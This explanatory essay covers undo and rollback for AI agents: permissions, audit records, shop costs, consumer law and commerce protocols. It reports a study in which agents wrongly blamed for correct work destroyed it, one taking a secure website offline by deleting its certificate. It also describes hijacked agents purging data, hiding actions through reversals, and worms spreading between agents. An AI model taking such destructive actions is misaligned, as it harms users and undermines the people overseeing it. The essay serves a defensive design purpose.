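Free cancellation lets someone take goods off the market without buying them. A rival could use an agent to reserve a hotel's rooms for a busy weekend and cancel just before the deadline, when the hotel has little time to sell them again. The agent wouldn't need stolen credentials, and each cancellation would look normal on its own.

The hotel can limit how many rooms one customer holds, shorten the free cancellation period or ask for a deposit. A travel agency with many real guests would run into the limit, and a deposit adds a cost for travelers whose plans change. Customers can also easily avoid per-account limits by opening more accounts, so the hotel has to look for shared payment cards and other links between accounts.

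Someone could cancel a competitor's order if the provider treats the reversal handle as proof of permission, because handles end up in logs and tool results that many people and programs can read. The handle should only identify the action, and the provider should check separately that the caller may reverse it. This slows handovers, because a program that takes over from a crashed agent needs its own permission to cancel.

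### Restored access and permanent deletion

Suppose a company removes a contractor's account in the morning, and that afternoon someone asks an agent to undo the day's changes. The agent may restore the account along with everything else. Restoring access has the same effect as granting it, so the provider should require the same permission for both. Waghmare and Sufi similarly never rate a change of access as restorable on their scale, even if the earlier state was saved. The drawback of requiring permission is that an employee locked out by an agent's mistake has to wait for an administrator.

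Restoring a backup can bring back old credentials by accident. Zheng and colleagues cite a user's report about Vault, a program for storing secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared in a restored database and nobody could revoke it. As with erasure requests, the provider should store its list of revoked and used credentials separately and reapply it after a restore.

A hijacked agent, meaning one that follows an attacker's instructions, could also undo a security fix or make a deletion permanent. A separate permission for purging, as in Google's guidelines, keeps the agent from emptying the trash, but restoring items and changing how long they are kept need their own permissions too:

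| Permission | What a hijacked agent could do with it | Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Remove data that people are using | Keep deleted data recoverable | Storage |
| Restore | Bring back a program version with a known security hole | Run the same checks as for a new version | An emergency rollback takes longer |
| Purge | Destroy the recoverable copies | Give this permission only to people, or enforce a waiting period | Urgent erasure of personal data takes longer |
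| Change how long deleted data is kept | Make the next deletions permanent sooner | Require a person's approval, and never apply the change to data already deleted | The customer pays longer for data it no longer wants |

Rate limits on reversals give the owner time to notice a hijacked agent, but they also slow down legitimate repairs. At 20 reversals an hour, undoing 2,000 mistaken edits would take more than four days. The limit should therefore apply to the agent's token, and the owner should be able to lift it.

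### A record that a reversal can't erase

If a reversal also removes the evidence of the original action, an attacker can use it to hide what happened. A restore made in good faith can also hide what happened, as in Khan's test, where CrewAI's total looked correct. In the case of the reused approval, the agent deleted two customers' data, but the manager's log shows permission for one. Only someone who compares that log with the log of deletions will notice.

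The provider should write this record itself and store it outside anything the customer or the agent can restore. Each entry should identify who made the original call, who approved it, who reversed it, and which effects remained. Callers can then add a reversal to the history but can't delete the action it reversed. The provider has to record the action when the agent takes it. *Always-On Agents* argues that a system which doesn't record the consequences of its actions can't implement rollback even in principle.

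Keeping a record of reversals takes up storage and creates a privacy risk. If the record contains the full text of every deleted message, it becomes another copy of data that someone wanted to erase. Identifiers, times and amounts are usually enough to trace a reversal, although even these can reveal something about a person.

### Should an agent reverse its own actions without asking?

The main argument for letting an agent reverse its own actions is speed. An agent that has accidentally made a document public can disable the public link within a second, while the document's owner may not read a warning for hours. The agent also has a record of the calls it made and their identifiers. If it had to ask for approval before each reversal, it would add to the requests that people already approve with little thought.

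*Parallax* (2026) proposes a system that saves the earlier state before any destructive action and can roll back the action if the action turns out to have broken a security rule. The system would still require a person's approval for irreversible actions outside the agent's own environment. It doesn't rely on the agent to recognize its own mistake, which is the weakest assumption in the case for self-reversal.

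Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested what agents do when someone wrongly blames their work. Each of the 365 tasks began with verifiably correct work that the agent had either just finished or taken over. Someone then blamed that work for a later problem, either in a message or in a note in the project's files. The workspace contained evidence supporting the work, but the facts that would settle the matter were on systems the agent couldn't reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for those facts.

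The 14 models' rates of damaging correct work ranged from 12.5% of runs for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60% for MiniMax M2.7. The damage included rollbacks, deletions and weakened security. Understanding the evidence was not enough to prevent it. Claude Opus 5 damaged correct work in 19.7% of runs, and in more than half of those it had first cited the evidence supporting the work.

In one task, a manager blamed a website's approved security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol recognized that the site needed the certificate for encrypted connections and had no replacement, but removed it anyway, which took the secure site offline. Three other models left the certificate in place and asked the provider to check. Agents were not much more careful with work they had just completed themselves, where average harm was about one percentage point lower than for work they had taken over.

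Mao and colleagues then tried three safeguards with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3 in four harnesses:

| Safeguard | Runs with damaged work |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9% |
| An instruction to find new evidence before reversing verified work | 13.2% |
| A block on destructive calls until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms again | 11.9% |
| The same block, but only when the agent seems to be accepting blame or ignoring evidence | 10.8% |

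These are large improvements, but every accusation in the test was false, which favoured caution. When an accusation is true, the decisive evidence may also be on a system the agent can't reach, and the same safeguards would then delay a reversal the user needs. Mao and colleagues didn't measure how often this would happen. Their results are strong evidence against letting an agent reverse work merely because someone complains, but much weaker evidence about an agent that discovers its own error.

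*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) separates requesting a rollback from performing it. The agent's rollback tool accepts only a reason and can't change anything by itself. The agent then returns to an earlier state with a note about what went wrong. A provider could separate reversals in the same way, checking the reason and the current state before making any change. It should not rely on the note to prevent a second payment, because the note describes a mistake and doesn't list the calls that were completed.

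An agent should probably be allowed to reverse its own recent action without asking if nobody else has used the result, the reversal can itself be undone, and the reversal doesn't move money, restore access or remove a protection. For example, an agent could close an unused public link it had opened by mistake, but it would have to ask before removing a certificate that a live website depends on. When it has to ask, it can often limit the damage while it waits, for example by asking a warehouse to hold a parcel instead of refunding the order. Even a reversible action can hurt someone before the agent reverses it, as Waghmare and Sufi point out, so an available undo doesn't justify skipping approval of the original action.

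## Who pays for reversals, and can providers be required to offer them?

The provider pays to build and run a reversal endpoint, but much of the benefit goes to the owners of agents that make mistakes. Some providers therefore won't offer one unless customers, insurers or lawmakers push them to. Consumers already have several legal rights to reverse a purchase, but lawmakers wrote these for people, and some don't help when an agent buys the wrong thing.

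### The proposal for rollback infrastructure

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) treat undo as something to build into the systems around agents instead of into the agents themselves. They compare training an agent to behave well with training drivers, and outside systems such as rollbacks with traffic lights and emergency lanes. Their rollback infrastructure includes both the mechanism that reverses an action and the interface for requesting the reversal.

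The most obvious use of reversal is to protect people whose agent has malfunctioned or been hijacked. It could also protect third parties. If one agent sends others a worm, a message that hijacks the agents that read it and gets them to pass it on, the operator of the messaging service could remove every copy. Reversal can also enable deals that people would otherwise avoid. Two people could let their agents trade on the condition that the payment is returned if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other.

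Chan and colleagues set out a research agenda and don't test any of this. No rollback could undo one of their examples, an agent leaking sensitive information. But they make the useful point that a rollback helps a provider's customers even if no other provider offers one, whereas a common language for agents is useless until both sides adopt it.

### What a rising cancellation rate costs a shop

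Chan and colleagues expect resistance from the businesses that would have to undo the actions. Online merchants may struggle to predict demand if the share of orders that customers reverse varies a lot. Somebody also has to review the reversal requests.

Suppose a shop receives 1,000 orders a month. Each cancellation costs it $8, made up of a $3 payment fee that it doesn't get back and $5 for packing and restocking.

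| Cancellation rate | Orders that stand | Monthly cost of cancellations | Cost per order that stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | $400 | $0.42 |
| 15% | 850 | $1,200 | $1.41 |
| 30% | 700 | $2,400 | $3.43 |

If *c* is the cancellation rate and *r* the cost of one cancellation, each remaining order has to bring in an extra *cr*/(1 − *c*) to cover the cancellations. This amount grows faster than *c* because more cancellations also leave fewer orders to share the cost. When *c* rises sixfold, from 5% to 30%, the cost per remaining order rises about eightfold. If the shop recovers the money through higher prices, customers who never cancel help pay for cancellations caused by other people's careless agents.

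An unpredictable rate also makes it hard to plan stock. If the rate is a steady 15%, the shop can stock 850 items and sell nearly all of them. If it swings between 5% and 25%, the shop needs from 750 to 950 items, and it will end some months with 200 unsold or with customers waiting.

The shop can limit both costs by offering free cancellation only until it packs the order. It then loses only the $3 fee on each cancelled order, which is 53 cents per completed order if 15% of orders are cancelled. The offer may also attract customers who would otherwise not let an agent buy anything. At a profit of $20 per order, 60 additional completed orders would cover the $1,200.

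### Moral hazard and co-payments

People have less reason to avoid mistakes when someone else pays for them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Chan and colleagues worry that if rollbacks were easy to get, developers would put less effort into oversight, users would watch their agents less closely, and whoever runs the rollbacks would bear the cost. They suggest that users could pay as they do for insurance, through a premium for access to rollbacks, a deductible (the part of a loss that the insured person bears first), or a co-payment for each reversal.

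In a second example, an owner's agent makes 1,000 purchases a month, 20 of them wrong, and each cancellation costs the shops $8. A better checking tool would prevent ten of the mistakes for $50 a month. It would save the shops $80, more than it costs, but an owner who can cancel for free saves nothing by buying it. With a co-payment of $6 per cancellation, the tool would save the owner $60, which is more than its price. Any co-payment above $5 would be enough, so the owner doesn't have to bear the full $8. Leaving part of the cost with the shop also gives it a reason to make cancelling cheaper.

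The drawback of a $6 co-payment is that nobody will pay it to return a $4 item bought by mistake. It also charges the user, although the developer usually has more control over how often the agent makes mistakes. Chan and colleagues ask whether access to rollbacks could depend on a measure of the agent's reliability. This would put more pressure on developers, because customers of an unreliable agent would lose their free cancellations and might switch to another. But it requires a measure that shops and insurers trust, and failure rates are hard to estimate.

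### Card disputes in the United States

Chan and colleagues cite American card disputes as a case where the government intervened to make reversal available. The main provision, the U.S. Code's *Correction of billing errors*, dates from 1974. It lets a customer dispute a charge by sending the card issuer a written notice, which must arrive within 60 days of the issuer sending the statement. The issuer has 30 days to acknowledge the notice. Within two billing cycles, and at most 90 days, it must either correct the account or investigate and explain why the charge is right. It can't try to collect the disputed amount until it has done so.

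The right covers a list of billing errors, including wrong amounts, miscalculations, charges for credit the customer never received, and charges for goods the customer didn't accept or the seller didn't deliver as agreed.

Suppose a customer asks an agent for 10 printer cartridges, and it orders 100 at $20 each. The shop ships 100 and charges $2,000. The statement matches the order, so the agent's mistake is probably not a billing error. It would be one if the agent had ordered 10 and the shop had charged for 100. A customer who refuses the parcel has a better argument, since Congress's list of billing errors includes goods not accepted by "the obligor or his designee". Congress wrote that phrase long before software could plausibly be a designee, but the shop may still reply that the agent was one and had accepted the cartridges.

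The last item on the list is any other error that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau describes in its rules, so the Bureau could presumably add some kinds of agent mistake without a new act of Congress.

The provision covers only consumer credit, which excludes payments made directly from a bank account and purchases by companies. Its penalty is also weak, because an issuer that ignores the procedure loses its right to at most $50 of the disputed amount. Issuers and card networks may offer customers more protection than the provision requires.

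### An error rule that protects the other side

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that most American states have adopted, covers mistakes in automated deals. The Arizona Legislature's version, *Effect of change or error*, lets individuals escape the result of an error they made while dealing with another person's "electronic agent" if that program gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The term "electronic agent" covers much simpler software than an AI agent, such as an online shop's order form.

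To use the rule, the individual has to report the error promptly, return or destroy the goods as the other side reasonably asks, and not have benefited from them. Mere access to information counts as a benefit, so a customer couldn't cancel the purchase of a market report after reading it. The parties can't exclude the rule by contract.

The rule doesn't cover the 100 cartridges, because the buyer's own program made the error. The drafters treated mistakes by the software itself as system errors and generally left them to the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake. They also regarded an order placed by someone's program as that person's act, so the buyer can't simply disown it.

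The rule can even work against an agent's owner. If someone selling a bicycle types $50 instead of $500 and a buyer's agent accepts at once, the seller may be able to cancel the sale. An agent that repeats the terms and waits for confirmation before buying is safer for both sides.

Another part of the same section could help the owner. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can cancel a deal if the other would have caught the error by following the procedure too. This includes software errors. For example, a shop could agree to query any order ten times larger than the customer's usual one. If it shipped the 100 cartridges without querying the order, the customer would have a good case for returning them. The shop might answer that the section covers only transmission errors and that the agent's message arrived exactly as written.

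### The EU's withdrawal function

European consumers have a broader right. They can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter whether they or their agent made the mistake. Exceptions include custom-made goods, perishable goods and sealed hygiene products, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New withdrawal button requirements for online contracts*. The right also doesn't apply to purchases by companies.

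Since 19 June 2026, online shops have had to let customers withdraw from a contract in the same place they made it, such as the shop's website or app (ECC Finland, *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function*). Under the adopted directive (Council of the EU, 2023), a control labelled "withdraw from contract here", or something equally clear, must be easy to find and stay available for the whole withdrawal period. The consumer gives or confirms a name, the contract and an electronic address for the reply, then presses a second control to confirm. Edwin Coe's *The EU's new withdrawal button* also describes these two steps. The shop must then send an acknowledgement in a lasting form, such as an e-mail, with the date and time of the withdrawal. The withdrawal is in time if the consumer submits it before the period ends.

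The withdrawal function is not yet an API endpoint. An agent that can operate a browser may be able to click through the page, but shops can word the controls differently and change the layout at any time. The directive doesn't require an idempotency key or a status call, so an agent whose connection drops has to look for the acknowledgement e-mail to find out whether the withdrawal went through. The agent could also withdraw by e-mail, since ECC Finland confirms that the older methods remain valid, but a person at the shop may have to read the message. The article on the withdrawal function refers only to the consumer, so it is unclear whether a shop may reject a statement sent by software on a consumer's behalf.

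Still, the statement contains only three pieces of information. A shop that has built the page has already done much of the work needed for an endpoint, but it would have to add a secure way to check that the agent is acting for the customer.

The penalties are also more serious than under the American provision. The Chartered Governance Institute mentions fines of up to 4% of annual turnover for widespread infringements, and says a withdrawal may be valid even if the shop never processes it. National governments had until 19 December 2025 to pass the necessary laws, but Chambers' *The withdraw here button* (2026) reports that Belgium had not done so by 1 June.

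| Right | Who can use it | Does it cover an agent's mistaken order? | How to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American card disputes | Consumers who paid on credit | Probably not, if the charge matches the order | Written notice to the card issuer |
| American error rule | Individuals dealing with someone else's program | No, unless the other side skipped an agreed error check | Prompt notice to the other party |
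| EU withdrawal | Consumers | Yes, for most purchases | Web page or app, form or e-mail |

### What the agent-shopping protocols offer

Several groups of companies have designed protocols that let an agent buy from many shops in the same way. The protocols could have included a standard call for cancelling an order or requesting a return, but so far they focus on completing the purchase.

Stripe and OpenAI developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which has an endpoint for cancelling a checkout but not an order. In ACP's *Checkout lifecycle*, a session enters the final state "completed" once payment succeeds, and nobody can cancel it after that. Even cancelling before payment is optional in OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*. Adyen's *Agentic cart API integration* also marks the call as optional and uses it to tell the merchant that the agent has abandoned a checkout.

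After a purchase, the merchant uses the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Agentic Checkout Webhooks API* to tell the agent's platform whether it has shipped or cancelled the order. The merchant also lists any refunds and whether each went to the original payment method or into store credit. Stripe describes webhooks with the same role in the April 2026 version. The customer has to start a cancellation or return through whatever the merchant offers outside these calls.

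The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google supports, comes closer to a reversal endpoint. Its *Order Capability* (version of 25 August 2026) defines a permission for managing orders that covers cancellations and returns, but the only operation it lists is "Get Order", which reads the order's current state. A customer can therefore give an agent permission to cancel an order, but the agent has no standard call for doing so. For returns, the protocol refers the customer to the order's page on the merchant's website.

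UCP is better at recording what happened. Merchants report refunds, returns, disputes and cancellations as adjustments, each with a status of pending, completed or failed. In one sample order, a customer buys three pairs of running shoes and gets $30 back for a defective pair. The adjustment lists the item and the amount, and the order still shows the original quantity. The specification recommends adding new entries over changing old ones. Merchants can also save a copy of the policies that applied at checkout, which would let an agent find the return deadline even if the shop later changes its terms.

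The Universal Commerce Protocol's roadmap describes post-order management as already part of the specification, but Google's *UCP is expanding to new industries, starting with Lodging and Food* lists support for tracking and returns as upcoming. Google's description is more accurate for returns, because a merchant can record a return but an agent can't request one.

Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, has implemented the order capability and advertises it automatically on every shop. But the access token in Shopify's *Order MCP* is read-only, and an agent can see only orders placed through that agent. A customer whose shopping agent made a mistake with an order therefore can't ask a different agent to look at it through Order MCP. UCP itself, though, lets customers authorize access to all their orders with a merchant.

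The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) links digital credentials into a record that others can verify, whether or not a person was present at the purchase. Such a record could help show that the customer approved 10 cartridges but the agent ordered 100. This makes a dispute easier to decide, but a merchant, a bank or the agent's developer still has to return the money.

### Who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing?

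Without a special agreement, the loss from the 100 cartridges would probably fall as follows.

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The agent of an American consumer ordered too many | The customer, unless the shop accepts returns |
| The agent of a European consumer ordered too many, and the customer withdrew in time | The shop, which loses at least its payment fee and handling costs |
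| A company's agent ordered too many | The company, unless its contract with the shop allows returns |
| The agent ordered 10, but the shop sent and charged for 100 | The shop |
| An attacker hijacked the agent and made it order 100 | Unclear, because the parties may disagree about whether the order was the customer's |

The agent's developer doesn't appear in the table, although it is often best placed to reduce such mistakes. Under ACP, the shop remains the merchant of record, which means it makes the sale and has to handle refunds. ACP is advertised to AI companies as a way to offer shopping without taking on that role. A customer could try to recover the money from the developer, but would need a contract or a law that makes the developer responsible.

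Chan and colleagues propose tying an agent's actions to a person or company that can answer for them, possibly including an insurer that has agreed to take on some of the responsibility. An injured party would then know whom to approach, but this wouldn't settle how the user, the developer and the shop should divide the loss.

### Competition, insurers, standards, customers and law

Competition works best when customers can see that a reversal is missing, but most don't test an undo before they need one. Railway fixed its API only after the PocketOS deletion became public, although another customer had already reported the same problem. A shop that offers generous reversals may also attract the owners of the least reliable agents. That would move it down the table of cancellation costs while its competitors stay at the top.

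An insurer could charge less to companies whose agents use only services with a tested undo. This would reward the providers of those services without requiring every customer to study their documentation. But insurers set prices from past losses, and a company may replace its AI model several times a year, so last year's claims could be a poor guide to future ones. Reversal endpoints would produce the records of failures that insurers need, so insurance will probably follow their adoption more than drive it.

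The standards route needs the least further work. UCP already names the permission and defines a format for reporting the result, so it lacks only the request itself. The Agentic Commerce Frontier (2026) reports that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined UCP's technical council in April 2026. Stripe also helped create ACP, so it could help make the same request work in both. But a standard can leave reversal optional, as ACP does with cancelling a checkout, and UCP's roadmap doesn't commit anyone to a particular feature. Standardization can also be slow, as with the idempotency header, which has been a draft for six years even though it costs merchants far less than returns do.

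Large platforms can move faster because they can make a feature compulsory. Shopify makes idempotency mandatory for certain calls, including refunds, according to *2026-04* (2026), the release notes for a version of its API. Programs that change stock levels must also give the quantity they expect to find, or explicitly decline the check. Shopify could presumably add a cancellation call to every shop, as it did with order access, and apply each merchant's own deadlines and fees. Large customers have similar power over their suppliers. A bank can refuse to sign with a cloud host that lacks a 30-day recovery period, and smaller customers benefit if the host then offers it to everyone.

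Laws can bind providers that customers and platforms cannot persuade. The EU's withdrawal function requires a particular way to reverse a contract, down to the wording of the controls, but the requirement took effect almost three years after the directive was adopted. A similar law could require any provider that lets people cancel or restore something on its website to offer the same through its API, on the same terms. Such a rule would have given the PocketOS agent's call the 48-hour hold that Railway's dashboard already had. A broader law requiring every action to be reversible would be a mistake, because it would rule out final payments.

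Even this narrower rule would cost merchants money. Many people never get around to using their right to cancel, but an agent would use it for them. Merchants would probably also receive more fraudulent claims. A co-payment is the obvious remedy, but it may not be available where the right to reverse is strongest. The EU directive, for instance, lets consumers withdraw from financial contracts "without penalty".
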